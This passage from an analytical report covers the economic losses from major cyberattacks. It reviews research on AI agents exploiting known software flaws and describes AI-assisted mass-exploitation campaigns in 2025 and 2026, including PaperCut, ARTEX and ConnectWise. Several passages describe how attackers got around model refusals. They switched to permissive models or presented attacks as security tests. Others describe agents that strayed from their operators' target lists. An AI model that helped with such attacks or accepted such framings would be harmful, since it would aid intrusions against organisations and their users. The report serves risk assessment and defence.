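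Nearly all of these long-run totals come from Tom Johansmeyer's research, so they are not independent of one another. He describes his latest article, *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes*, as a first step. The totals also include only events large enough to count as catastrophes, so their average is a poor guide to the harm from an ordinary campaign. The break-ins through React2Shell, for example, have caused no known loss close to a billion dollars. Treating WannaCry as typical would make an estimate of expected harm far too high.

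Loss estimates in the hundreds of billions of dollars have to come from models. The University of Delaware's *Concerted Global Cyber Attack Could Disrupt Global Economy* describes a scenario in which an imaginary ransomware attack called Bashe hits 600,000 businesses within 24 hours and costs almost $200 billion. That is about $330,000 per business, which is believable for a company that has to stop work, but the number of businesses is harder to believe. In a 2017 scenario from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, a flaw in widely used software caused at most $28.7 billion in damage, according to International Business Times' *What Does A Cyberattack Cost?*. Neither scenario is evidence that such an attack is likely, but the historical record isn't grounds for ruling one out either, since WannaCry stopped locking machines on its first day only because its makers had left a way to switch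 it off.

### Why some attacks did so much more damage

The number of organisations an attack reaches is a poor guide to the harm it does. By the insurers' estimate, MOVEit cost about $360,000 per affected organisation. The eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly lost about $227 million each. Their very large size explains part of the difference, but the rest has more to do with how the malware spread and what its makers wanted.

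WannaCry and NotPetya could spread by themselves, so they reached machines that no outsider could have contacted directly. NHS trusts with more staff were more likely to be infected, partly because the worm could travel through their large Windows networks. Cl0p, by contrast, took what was on the MOVEit servers. A worm also spreads faster than its victims can respond, and its makers don't need to spend time on each victim. But they lose control of it, as when NotPetya disrupted companies far outside Ukraine, and a criminal who wants to be paid may prefer an attack he can control.

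Motive matters for the same reason. Criminals have little to gain from destroying a company that might otherwise pay them, and some make more money if the victim never notices the break-in. NotPetya's makers had no such reason for restraint. Past criminal campaigns may therefore understate what attackers could do with the same access. Wiping 19,000 servers would cause much more disruption than collecting passwords from them, but few people have wanted to do that kind of damage so far.

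Dependence on suppliers made both MOVEit and NotPetya worse. With MOVEit, one break-in at a payroll company or pension contractor exposed the data of many customers. With NotPetya, customers whose own computers kept working lost money because Maersk or FedEx couldn't deliver. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost the most. Breaking into one weakly defended company that ten thousand small shops depend on may therefore do more harm than breaking into all the shops, even though a threshold that counted only victims would rank it as less dangerous.

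Finally, the harm grows the longer victims can't work. The NHS ended its emergency response to WannaCry after a week. Six weeks after NotPetya, FedEx's European business was still processing some orders by hand, and its customers were waiting for deliveries and invoices. Maersk rebuilt its network in ten days, but it had the money to bring in whatever help it needed. None of the four episodes shows how long thousands of small organisations would take to recover if a destructive worm hit them all at once.

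## How well AI agents exploit known flaws in tests

WannaCry's makers could download a finished exploit, but more often an attacker has only the patch or a short public description of the flaw and has to work out how to exploit it. That used to take a skilled person. Since 2024, researchers have been testing whether an AI agent can do it alone. An agent is a language model connected to tools such as a browser and a terminal, so it can act, see the result and choose its next step.

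### GPT-4 and 15 known flaws

For *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (2024), Fang, Bindu and colleagues collected 15 publicly known flaws in free software and ran the vulnerable programs on isolated machines. The flaws affected websites, Python packages and software that keeps programs on a server separate from one another. Eight of the 15 were rated high or critical in severity.

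The agent was a simple 91-line program that gave a language model a browser, a terminal, web search, a file editor and a way to run programs. Its prompt included instructions to be creative and not to give up. For each flaw, the agent received the public description, which often doesn't explain how to carry out an attack.

The researchers gave each model five tries at each flaw. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, succeeded at least once on 13 of the 15 flaws, or 87 percent. It succeeded on 40 percent of all tries. GPT-3.5, eight open models, and two free security tools (ZAP and Metasploit) exploited none of the flaws. The comparison with the tools is the weakest part of the result, because Fang and colleagues couldn't run them on several of the flaws and Metasploit's exploits are ready-made.

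One run with GPT-4 cost $3.52 on average, nearly all of it for the web pages and logs the model had to read. At a 40 percent success rate, each successful exploit cost $8.80. The researchers estimated that a human expert would need half an hour at $50 an hour, or $25. Half an hour looks too short, because some of the same researchers needed 5 to 24 hours per flaw when they built a larger test a year later, although that included setting up the vulnerable software.

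Without the descriptions, GPT-4 exploited only one of the flaws, or 7 percent. It usually settled on one type of attack and tried variations of it without trying another type. It identified the right flaw in five cases but exploited only one of them, so the descriptions must have helped it carry out attacks as well as find flaws.

The dispute over thresholds is about models like this one. It would stay below a threshold that requires new vulnerabilities, such as Amazon's, but it had some ability to attack systems whose owners hadn't installed a patch.

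With only 15 flaws tested, it is hard to say how capable the agents are. Even if the flaws were a random sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 62 to 96 percent. The sample wasn't random, because the researchers could only include flaws they managed to reproduce.

The agent may also have found published exploits through its web search. Fang and colleagues point out that it exploited nine of the 11 flaws that became public after GPT-4's training data ended. GPT-4 is therefore unlikely to have memorised the answers, but the agent could still have looked them up during the test. An attacker would benefit either way, but the difference matters for uplift because an attacker who can search the web could have copied the same exploit without GPT-4.

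The researchers withheld their prompt from the public version because OpenAI asked them to, though they offered to share it on request. Outsiders therefore couldn't easily check the results.

Most of the flaws were in web software. This makes the test weaker evidence that AI can hack in general, but it matters less for mass exploitation, because mass attackers usually look for web software. A more serious problem is that seven of the 15 flaws were cross-site scripting or request forgery, which work through the browser of someone using the site. An attacker has to wait for that person to open a page, and can't simply send the exploit to every server that responds.

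In *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2024), a follow-up from the same group, Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues replaced the single agent with a team. A planning agent explored the website and sent specialist agents to try different types of attack. On 14 real flaws, without descriptions, the team did up to 4.3 times as well as earlier agents. *AutoPentest* (2025), a later paper on hacking agents, puts the team's success rate at 53 percent over five tries and notes that the researchers stopped the agents from looking up the flaws online. It also questions the term "zero-day", since the flaws were public and only the agents didn't know about them. Still, the result suggests that the 7 percent reflected a crude agent as much as the limits of GPT-4.

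### Forty critical flaws

The larger test was *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI later used when it rated GPT-5.3-Codex. It covered 40 flaws in free web applications, all rated critical and published within a six-week period in 2024. For each flaw, the researchers built a working copy of the application and an exploit to prove that an attack was possible. The agent could succeed in any of eight ways, such as crashing the site, reading a secret table in the database or logging in as the administrator.

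The agents ran on GPT-4o, and every reported success rate for them is far below the 87 percent in the 2024 study. The paper's abstract gives a best rate of 13 percent, while its results section gives 13 percent without descriptions and 25 percent with them. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists the same original results as 10 and 12.5 percent. GPT-4o was a newer model than the GPT-4 used in 2024, so the difference must come largely from the flaws and the test conditions.

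Part of the success also came from sqlmap, a free program that finds and exploits a common type of database flaw. Attackers were using it long before language models existed. The best team of agents used sqlmap, and 68 percent of the team's successes without descriptions of the flaws consisted of getting into databases.

The scoring had faults too. In one type of task, the original scoring program looked for a particular command in the database's log without checking that the database had carried it out. According to Fan and colleagues, this could exaggerate performance by 32.5 percent. In another, an agent could pass by contacting a server itself when it was supposed to make the target do so. The scoring program also sometimes counted the normal start-up activity of WordPress, a popular program for building websites, as a successful attack.

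These faults may have raised the most striking score on the test, the 90 percent that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. OpenAI used the first version of CVE-Bench and only 34 of its 40 tasks, so Fan and colleagues don't compare the score directly with their own. But the faults could hardly explain all of a rise from around 10 percent to 90 percent in less than a year, especially as the model had no descriptions to work from.

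Fan and colleagues tested four open models from China, including Kimi-K2.5, on a corrected version of the test. With a description, a basic agent succeeded on the first try in 16 to 26 percent of tasks, depending on the model. The researchers then had the model diagnose each failure and rewrite the agent's instructions, its notes on technique and the way it read its command results. Several revised versions then tried again, up to a total of 16 attempts. Kimi-K2.5 solved 45 percent of the tasks this way, compared with 37.5 percent when the unrevised agent had 16 tries.

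In 2026 the strongest closed model seems to have been well ahead of models that anyone can download. But the open models were better than anything in the original CVE-Bench results, and nobody can withdraw them. Their users can also keep improving the agent without retraining the model, so a developer's test before release may understate what the model will do a few months later.

The advantage of having a description of the flaw has also shrunk. Kimi-K2.5 solved 37.5 percent of the tasks without one, only three fewer tasks than with one. Solving a task without a description isn't quite the same as finding a new flaw in well-examined software, because the agent can succeed by using any weakness in the application. In one CVE-Bench task, an agent broke into a payroll program through its login form, which was easier than exploiting the flaw the researchers had in mind.

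### From a patch to a working exploit

*FORGE* (2026) summarises several systems that other researchers have built to exploit catalogued flaws in bulk. One, CVE-GENIE, rebuilds the vulnerable program from its public code and then tries to attack it. It succeeded with 51 percent of 841 flaws, in programs written in 22 languages, at a cost of $2.77 per flaw. Another, PoCGen, had a 77 percent success rate on a selected set of JavaScript packages.

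*CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) reports that about 248 new flaws entered the public catalogue every day as of March 2026. At $2.77 each, trying all of them would have cost an attacker less than $700 a day. Most of that money would be wasted, since CVE-GENIE needs the program's code, and many flaws are in closed software or in programs that nobody can reach from the internet. Such systems also usually produce a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real but may do nothing useful for an attacker. According to the same paper, the expense of the best models and their refusals hold back this kind of work. To address both, the paper presents a small model trained specifically to write exploits, which would presumably avoid these problems.

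Shehada and Qian (2026) set a much harder task in *Aftershock*. The exploits had to be complete, built from patches alone, and able to work with a phone's normal protections switched on. Android phones run a modified version of Linux, and Linux fixes are public long before they reach those phones. The researchers started with 10,301 Linux flaws catalogued between January 2024 and September 2026, then removed those that an ordinary app couldn't reach or that seemed unlikely to help an attacker, which left 152.

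For each of the 152 flaws, the researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol the patch and a simulated phone, and asked it to trigger the flaw from an ordinary app. It succeeded with 38. They then asked it to turn each of the 38 into an app that took full control of the phone, and stopped once the model had cost $1,250. The model couldn't search the web. Seventeen apps passed a check in which a separate program installed the app on a fresh simulated phone and looked for a secret that only an intruder with full control could read.

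Successful exploits took a median of 14 hours of the agent's working time and cost a median of $321. Including failures and filtering, the researchers spent $28,770, or $1,692 per successful exploit. Sixteen of the 21 failed attempts ended because they ran out of budget, so an attacker with more money would probably have produced more exploits. Ten of the 38 flaws already had published exploits. The agent couldn't see them, but it wrote its own for seven of the ten.

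None of these exploits would be enough for a campaign like the ones against React2Shell, because the attacker first has to get an app onto the phone. The study is more useful as a measure of how hard it is to adapt an exploit that works on one configuration to work on many, which mass exploitation requires. Shehada and Qian asked the agent to adapt each of its 17 exploits to two other versions of the Android kernel, the core of the operating system, and all 34 adaptations worked. The median cost was about $12 for a later version in the same series and $33 for a version in a neighbouring series, though a few difficult cases raised the average to about $124. On real Pixel phones, 12 of 14 attempts succeeded.

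Of the 17 finished exploits, 15 worked in at least eight of ten runs on fresh simulated phones. One of the other two worked three times, and the other worked once. Reliability matters to a mass attacker because each failed attempt may crash the victim's machine or alert its owner.

### The newest models

Developers now report results on bigger sets of known flaws. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks in which the agent must trigger a known flaw in open-source software. In ExploitGym, the agent must produce a working attack. The flaws are in Linux and in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The table combines scores from *Section 3* (a summary of an Anthropic system card), Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

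| Model | Triggers a known flaw (CyberGym) | Exploits a known flaw (ExploitGym) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 51% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 26% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, for vetted defenders | 85.6% | 39.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | – | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 30.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 42.4% |

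The best models can trigger more than four in five known flaws, but they exploit fewer than half of the flaws in the harder test. Shehada and Qian found a similar gap, with 38 flaws triggered and 17 exploited. The two columns cover different sets of flaws, so they measure the gap only roughly. Both also cover software that its makers have spent years protecting. A carelessly written web application on a neglected server is probably easier to attack.

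On a third test, ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on the main set but 39 percent on flaws from June to August 2026. The newer flaws may be harder, or the model may have learned about the older ones in training. Recent flaws matter most to a mass attacker because the number of unpatched machines is highest in the first days after a patch is released.

OpenAI measured its highest cyber scores without the safeguards it applies to customers, as noze points out, so an ordinary user would get less from the model. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's evaluations as a lower bound, since better prompts or longer runs could reveal abilities that testers missed.

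Models have improved more slowly at the stages of an attack that come after breaking in. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that, as of late 2025, models had risen from near zero to roughly 60 percent on the hardest of the company's short tasks within a few months, but still needed people to guide them in large, realistic networks. They chose sensible individual commands but lost track of earlier findings about the network, or kept following a plan that had stopped working.

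By September 2026 this weakness was less clear. In Irregular's simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 94 percent of the time and GPT-6 Astra every time. Astra also completed one scenario that no earlier OpenAI model had solved. But one more solved scenario is weak evidence of how Astra would do in ten thousand unfamiliar networks.

### From a list of flaws to a population of machines

A score on these tests is the share of flaws that an agent can exploit, counting each flaw equally. Mass exploitation depends on how many machines have each flaw, so a developer who looks only at the scores could misjudge which agent is the greater threat. Suppose a test contains 40 flaws, one of which is open on 100,000 servers and the others on 500 servers each. An agent that can exploit only the common flaw scores 2.5 percent but threatens 84 percent of the vulnerable servers, while an agent that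 can exploit all the others scores 97.5 percent and threatens 16 percent.

The tests also give the agent its target. In CVE-Bench, the agent receives the address of an application the researchers know is vulnerable. A real attacker first has to find reachable servers, which is easy and which botnet operators already do with scripts. The attacker then has to work out which of those servers an exploit will work on, which can be much harder, as it was with Log4j.

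Shehada and Qian's agent had an even greater advantage, because it could read the code of the exact version it was attacking and had full control of a practice copy, where it could find out why its attempts failed. An attacker can build practice copies of the most common configurations, but not of a server that a stranger set up in an unusual way years ago. The 34 successful adaptations suggest that, with those practice copies, an agent could cheaply adapt exploits to the common configurations.

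Nobody defends the systems in most of these tests. This is a serious omission for hardened targets, and Irregular's evasion tests, where Astra succeeded only about half the time, suggest how much active defense could matter. The tests are more realistic for soft targets, since many neglected servers have nobody watching them. But even these servers may have some protection if the company that hosts them filters out well-known attacks.

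Most tests of known flaws don't measure what an agent can do after it breaks in. CVE-Bench ends when the agent has, for example, created a file on the server or copied one table from its database, and *Aftershock* ends when the agent has read a secret from one phone. Neither tests whether the agent could tell a valuable server from a worthless one, reach the machines behind it, or do so for thousands of victims in the week before they install the patch.

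This leaves a gap in the evidence about cost as well. An attacker who pays $1,692 for an exploit and uses it on 20,000 servers spends about 8 cents per server, so even a large fall in the price of exploits would hardly change his cost per victim. If an agent has to work through every server separately, at the $3.52 that one run with GPT-4 cost in 2024, the total is about $70,000. Studies of exploit-writing measure in detail what it costs to produce an exploit, but not what it costs to run an agent on each server, which depends on how long the agent needs inside each network and how often it obtains something of value.

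## What AI-run mass attacks achieved in 2025 and 2026

Several attackers accidentally revealed what AI agents do inside victims' networks by leaving their working files open on the internet. The most informative files come from a 2026 campaign against PaperCut, a program that schools and businesses use to manage printing.

### The PaperCut campaign

Many organisations run PaperCut on their own server, which is usually connected to the office's Windows network. By default the program has full control of that server. One flaw let outsiders change PaperCut's settings without logging in, and a second let them use a changed setting to run their own code. Attackers were already exploiting both flaws when the manufacturer disclosed them and released an emergency patch on 27 August 2026.

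Four days later, when the flaws had become n-days, a new operator began attacking. GreyNoise, a company that records scanning and attacks across the internet, thinks he probably speaks Russian. He gave much of the work to AI agents running on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The model ran commands and edited files through Codex, an OpenAI program, but he used none of OpenAI's own models, so the refusals OpenAI trains into them didn't apply.

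He started from an empty workspace on the afternoon of 31 August. The agents downloaded the manufacturer's warning, compared the program before and after the patch, and tested an exploit on a practice network. Just under four hours after he started, they ran commands on a victim's server in Australia. A little over two hours later, they controlled that organisation's Windows network. The main attack began the next morning and reached 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the afternoon of 2 September, about 31 hours after the main attack began, the campaign had entered at least 440 servers in 48 countries. The servers belonged to 395 organisations that GreyNoise could name and some that it couldn't.

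The campaign reached many servers but rarely gained control of a whole network. The attackers collected login credentials from 280 of the 440 servers, and operating system or Windows domain secrets from 147. They became domain administrator in 12 organisations, about 3 percent. (The figure may be 13, since GreyNoise's timeline includes the Australian takeover but its table by country lists none in Australia.) These takeovers took between five and 144 minutes, and one, at an American high school, took seven. The attackers then copied the credentials of every account on the network.

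These 12 organisations had other weaknesses besides the missing PaperCut patch. Some had not fixed Windows flaws from 2021. Others had left the credentials for a powerful account on the PaperCut server, or installed PaperCut on the machine that controls the network.

The agents might have taken over more networks if the operator had been more active. GreyNoise attributes delays of several days at some victims to his inaction. Its timeline lists eight takeovers alongside the 78 break-ins of the first hour, a rate of about 10 percent. At that rate, there would have been about 40 takeovers across all 395 organisations. But inaction can't explain everything, because the operator's records from 3 September mark 367 systems on Windows networks as failed or incomplete.

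Education accounted for 204 of the 440 servers and seven of the 12 takeovers. GreyNoise attributes this to PaperCut's customer base rather than any preference by the attacker. Eight of the servers belonged to health or social care, nine to the public sector and six to finance or insurance, and none of these organisations lost its domain administrator account.

### The operator and his agents

Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes in more detail what the human operator and the AI each did. The security company stopped an attack on one PaperCut server, traced it to the operator's machine and found his working folder open to anyone. The folder contained notes in which an AI assistant recorded what it had finished, what had failed and what to do next. The notes mention a "user" who asked for certain material and interrupted a long scan.

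The program that attacked the servers was ordinary code, according to Blackpoint Cyber, although GreyNoise writes of hundreds of AI agents. It could process 200 targets at once and retry failures up to 100 times. So the most striking speed, 11 organisations in 26 seconds, probably came more from a parallel script than from agents analysing each victim. The AI was useful between runs, for working out why attempts had failed and changing the program.

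A summary from 1 September sorts 291 failed attacks by cause. In 161 cases the attack reached its last step but the expected output never appeared, and in 56 the server rejected the change to its settings. In another 60 the exploit worked, but the attackers couldn't create an administrator account afterwards. The assistant divided these 60 into servers that had refused permission and servers that belonged to no Windows domain or didn't run Windows. After one repair to the way the program connected to servers, the program completed its attack on eight more victims. One of the assistant's checks counted attacks as successful before they were, and one of its changes undid an earlier repair, but it later corrected both mistakes.

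This campaign comes closer than any published test to the work that scripts do badly, because the agents were adapting an attack to servers that strangers had set up in different ways. But they didn't do it alone. When their own exploit was unreliable, the operator's program switched to one from Metasploit, a free collection of exploits. Blackpoint Cyber calls the campaign "not evidence of fully autonomous exploitation" and could not tell which model had made each change.

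The success rate is hard to calculate because the target lists kept changing. The 440 servers are 44 percent of the 1,005 addresses on an early list, but 11 percent of the 4,107 on the longest list that Blackpoint Cyber recovered.

The operator also wanted to avoid 28 countries, including Russia, China and most of the other former Soviet republics, but GreyNoise counted 20 victims' servers in eight of them: nine in South Africa, five in Brazil, and one each in China, Kazakhstan, Namibia, Nigeria, Pakistan and Zimbabwe. (Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* adds Russia, but GreyNoise's table has no Russian victims.) GreyNoise thinks the agents departed from their instructions and doesn't know why. Blackpoint Cyber found that the list changed during the campaign, and that a later instruction ruled out Brazil, South Africa, Nigeria and Zimbabwe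 for new stages of the attack. Those four countries account for 16 of the 20 servers, so inconsistent lists may explain the attacks as much as agents departing from their instructions. Either way, the operator had imperfect control over whom he attacked, which would matter a lot if someone used the same methods to destroy data.

### What became of the victims

The operator's motive is unknown. GreyNoise thinks he may have been collecting access for other criminals, and notes that earlier attacks through PaperCut led to extortion. GreyNoise arranged for incident-response companies to warn the victims. Six weeks after the campaign, Hunt.io, a company that searches for attackers' servers, published *Inside a PaperCut Attacker's AI Toolkit* (2026). The operator's files contained data from 46 Windows domains and showed that he could still enter 45 victims' networks when Hunt.io captured the files.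 Hunt.io passed the data to the affected countries' computer emergency teams, which took responsibility for notifying the victims.

None of the three companies reports a ransom demand, a shutdown or the publication of stolen files. The remaining harm is the cost of cleaning the servers and changing the passwords, and the risk of later attacks on victims who didn't do so. The campaign's losses would reach $1 billion only if the 395 named organisations lost an average of $2.5 million each. That is very unlikely for a group in which schools and colleges are so prominent, unless somebody uses the stolen access for something much worse.

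The three accounts agree on most points, but all of them rely heavily on what one attacker left on one machine, so they are less independent than they look. Blackpoint Cyber saw an attack from the victim's side, which confirms that the campaign was real but can't confirm 440 break-ins. Hunt.io counted 2,165 logged attempts and only five confirmed interactive sessions, in which the attacker could type commands and see the replies. This doesn't necessarily contradict GreyNoise, because an attacker can run a command on a server without opening such a session. But it suggests that "compromised" can mean anything from a server that ran one command to a network the attacker controlled.

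### An agent that chose its own targets

In an earlier campaign, the operator let the agent choose even which flaw to exploit, and the results were much poorer. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced the campaign to a Chinese speaker in Zhuhai who sent orders through Telegram to an agent running on a DeepSeek model.

In a session on 7 May 2026, the agent downloaded a public exploit for Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. It found 84 installations, one of which seemed vulnerable, but the exploit needed a setting that this server didn't have. The agent then surveyed ten product families and settled on n8n, a popular tool for automating office tasks. From 25,209 n8n installations in China, it sampled about 100, checked roughly 40 and found three with vulnerable versions. It couldn't enter any of them, because the exploit needed a publicly accessible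 form and theirs required a login. It scanned more than 50 other installations and found no suitable form.

The operator attacked more than 460 systems, partly with the agent and partly by hand. He stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 other servers, all by hand. Unit 42 also found signs of an attack on another batch of systems, but he had deleted the list of targets. The agent compromised nobody, but it exposed the whole operation when it responded to an order by sharing the operator's entire home folder on the internet.

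Unit 42 considers the agent's failure narrow because servers with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. But an exploit that doesn't fit the server's configuration is the usual obstacle to mass exploitation, as PHP2Shell showed, and the agent didn't overcome it. Unit 42 also claims the agent did hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes, which seems too high an estimate for a session in which it checked the versions of about 40 servers.

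Less than four months later, the PaperCut operator did far better with a model from the same company. His agents developed their own exploit, had a practice network and kept returning to their failures. The agent in May relied on other people's exploits and moved to a new product when an exploit didn't fit. The flaws they targeted also differed, so it is impossible to tell how much the better method contributed.

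### ARTEX and ConnectWise

Attackers can now download such a system ready-made. In July 2026 a developer using the name Autumn-27 published ARTEX, a free program whose AI agents explore a network, break into it and copy data. The developer said it was only for authorised security tests, and withdrew it in October after attackers adopted it. Copies still circulate. The FBI warned about ARTEX on 13 November. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*, the bureau found that attackers mostly connected it to cheap DeepSeek models, which showed no sign of refusing when the user described the attack as a security test.

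The FBI considers ARTEX particularly good at finding systems that their owners overlook, such as supplier portals and old services, which can be poorly defended even when the rest of an organisation is well protected. The bureau also warned that some intruders had gained privileged access within three hours of choosing a target, although International Business Times' *FBI Sounds Alarm as Artex AI Hacking Tool Breaches Networks* notes that these were the fastest cases, not the average.

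Several groups have used ARTEX, an AI hacking tool, against many organisations. The security company CrowdStrike found that a Chinese espionage group, Vapor Panda, had used it against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine of those organisations, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. Police arrested seven suspects from a South Korean gang over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The attacks, most of which used ARTEX, yielded about 8.2 million records. In a separate case, attacks on South Korean banks exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. International Business Times reports that the banks lacked multi-factor authentication.

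The ARTEX attack with the widest reach involved ConnectWise, which sells software to the firms that small companies hire to run their computers. Its backup program has standing permission to read and write data in customers' Microsoft 365 accounts, where they keep their email and documents. In October 2026 attackers obtained the program's credential, which worked for every organisation that had given the program access. Investigators don't know how the attackers got it. Microsoft blames a group it calls Storm-0940, which it says is aligned with the Chinese state.

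Reports differ on how many organisations the attackers entered. Infosecurity Magazine reported that they accessed accounts at more than 2,250 organisations, but the FBI's phrase was "attempted authentication", as quoted in Yeni Şafak's *FBI warns hackers use AI-powered ARTEX framework to automate attacks*. The security company Huntress confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 organisations and later put the number above 300, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack*. Microsoft acknowledged that a successful sign-in doesn't prove that anyone read or copied data, according to The Vanguard USA's *Microsoft ties Storm-0940 and ARTEX AI to ConnectWise attack*.

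Microsoft's figure of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute needs the same caution, because Tom's Hardware explains that it was the peak rate of an earlier effort to guess passwords at eight organisations. The group made more than 151,000 guesses there, all of them wrong. Help Net Security's *ConnectWise suspends Cloud Backup service after attackers abuse its Microsoft 365 access* (2026) reports that once the group had the stolen credential, it worked through ConnectWise's customers in a fixed order, a few seconds apart, and that Huntress took this as a sign of a script with a target list. An ordinary script could have signed in to all of the accounts, though AI agents may have helped the group explore them afterwards.

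Huntress found one clearly hostile takeover among the organisations it monitors. The intruders gave a ConnectWise program full administrator rights and, within about five minutes, planted new credentials that would have worked until 2028. ConnectWise suspended its backup service and two others. About a week after the attack, it had only begun to restore the backups.

A ConnectWise customer could have installed every patch and still been exposed through its supplier, as many victims of the MOVEit attacks were. A threshold for attacks on unpatched systems would therefore miss attacks that reach many companies through one supplier.

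### Exploits written for mass use

Google announced in November 2026 that an attacker had automated every step from a new patch to an attack. Its researchers had found an unprotected server containing exploit_agent, a system that uses several language models. The system compares popular web applications before and after a patch, looks for the flaw the patch fixed, writes an exploit and runs it. According to Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*, this was the first time Google had seen attackers automate both discovery and exploitation with no human involved.

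This case is the closest to the ability in dispute, which is breaking into unpatched systems without human help. But neither Help Net Security nor TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* gives a number of victims or a success rate. The server held stolen data, so there were some victims, and the operator seems to have been interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. A comment in his files calls the system a "pilot". He also had a script for removing other attackers' backdoors, so he evidently expected some of his targets to have been hacked already.

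In May 2026 Google described a plan by several well-known criminal groups to work together and use a zero-day in a mass attack on users of a popular free program for managing computers over the web. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) states with high confidence that an AI model helped the groups find the flaw and write the exploit. The code contained many tutorial-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of language models.

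The flaw let attackers skip the second step of a two-step login, but they still needed each victim's password, which would have limited the campaign. Google warned the program's developers and believes it may have prevented the attack. Mistakes in the criminals' code had probably hindered it too, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026).

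Amazon's threshold requires new vulnerabilities, so a model that helped find this zero-day could well meet it, although the plan has no known victims. A model that could do only what the PaperCut agents did would not meet it, because both PaperCut flaws were already public.

In the best-known case from 2025, the attackers chose their victims, so it was not mass exploitation. That September, Anthropic detected a group using its Claude models to spy on about 30 organisations, and linked the group to the Chinese state. The Congressional Research Service's *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* explains that, by Anthropic's account, the models did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people chose the targets and approved the thefts of data. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* quotes security researchers who doubted this, including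 Bob Rudis, who worked at GreyNoise, and another who wanted to see the logs.

### Breadth, depth and harm compared

| Case | Breadth | Depth | Human role | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCut, August–September 2026 | 440 servers, 395 named organisations | Domain administrator in 12 | Set the aims, interrupted runs | Stolen credentials; no known ransom or shutdown |
| Unit 42's case, May 2026 | Over 460 systems attacked; data taken from three organisations, commands run on 11 servers | No known control of a whole network | Carried out every successful attack | Data theft |
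| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Not published | Backdoor and network-mapping scripts; results not published | None between patch and attack, according to Google | Some stolen data |
| ConnectWise, October 2026 | Sign-ins attempted at over 2,250 organisations, successful at over 300 | Full administrator rights in at least one | Unclear; Microsoft says ARTEX needs little | Three services suspended; extent of data theft unknown |
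| Vapor Panda, 2026 | Over 200 organisations targeted, at least nine compromised | Not published | Not published | Not published |
| South Korean gang, 2026 | Over 90 organisations attacked | Not published | Seven suspects arrested | About 8.2 million records stolen |
| AI-built zero-day, May 2026 | No known victims | None known | Planned the campaign | None known |

Attackers with AI agents have entered hundreds of organisations in a single campaign, but there is little evidence that they took control of more than a few. The React2Shell campaign of November 2026, which attackers also ran with AI help, reached far more machines than the PaperCut campaign but about as many organisations. Microsoft says, however, that Storm-0940 gained lasting privileged access at "many" organisations in its wider campaign, but gives no number.

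A low rate of deep break-ins is reassuring only while campaigns stay this size. If agents entered 10,000 organisations and took control of the network in 3 percent of them, 300 organisations would need to rebuild at about the same time. The rate would probably also rise with better models or a more persistent operator.

Google's researchers say that current attack tools "trade stealth for velocity". The tools send a lot of traffic and leave traces that make them easier to catch. Almost 98 percent of Storm-0940's password guesses hit locked accounts. Cloudflare's filter blocked the attack on at least one PaperCut target. Security software on victims' machines stopped some of the agents' programs, but the agents then looked for another way to collect the same credentials.

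Noise is a serious handicap for these tools against a well-defended target, where somebody will respond to the alarm, but it matters little against a school whose server nobody watches. The tools are therefore better suited to poorly defended targets for now. Google expects groups that depend on secrecy to use them selectively, partly because the models also invent details, but it expects the tools to become stealthier.

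Most of these attackers did not use the most capable models. The PaperCut and Zhuhai operators relied on DeepSeek, as did most of the ARTEX users whose systems the FBI's notice describes. The Zhuhai operator had also set up tools from OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused his forbidden requests and that it had disabled an account it believes was his. Such safeguards seem to have pushed him towards a more permissive model without stopping him. They don't always drive attackers to other models, since whoever attacked the South Korean banks reportedly combined ARTEX with Anthropic's Claude Code. Attackers could probably have achieved more with the strongest models of 2026 and no safeguards than they did with DeepSeek models.

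### Campaigns that nobody sees

Most of this evidence comes from companies that sell protection against the attacks they describe. Unit 42's report recommends Palo Alto Networks' products, and GreyNoise's includes an advertisement for its service. These companies have a reason to stress the attacks' speed and autonomy, and reporters often stress them further. That incentive makes the companies' less alarming findings more credible, such as GreyNoise's finding that only 12 of the victims in its report lost control of their networks and Unit 42's finding that the agent compromised nobody.

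Investigators learned about the PaperCut operator, the Zhuhai operator and exploit_agent from servers that the attackers had left open. Careful attackers don't leave their servers open, and their campaigns may have gone deeper. Their victims would have no easy way to tell that AI was involved, since an exploit looks much the same whoever wrote it. Attackers whose agents achieved nothing are just as hard to see, because they leave few victims to investigate and no one has much reason to write about them. The known cases therefore show that a single operator can enter hundreds of organisations in two days, but not how often such attempts succeed.

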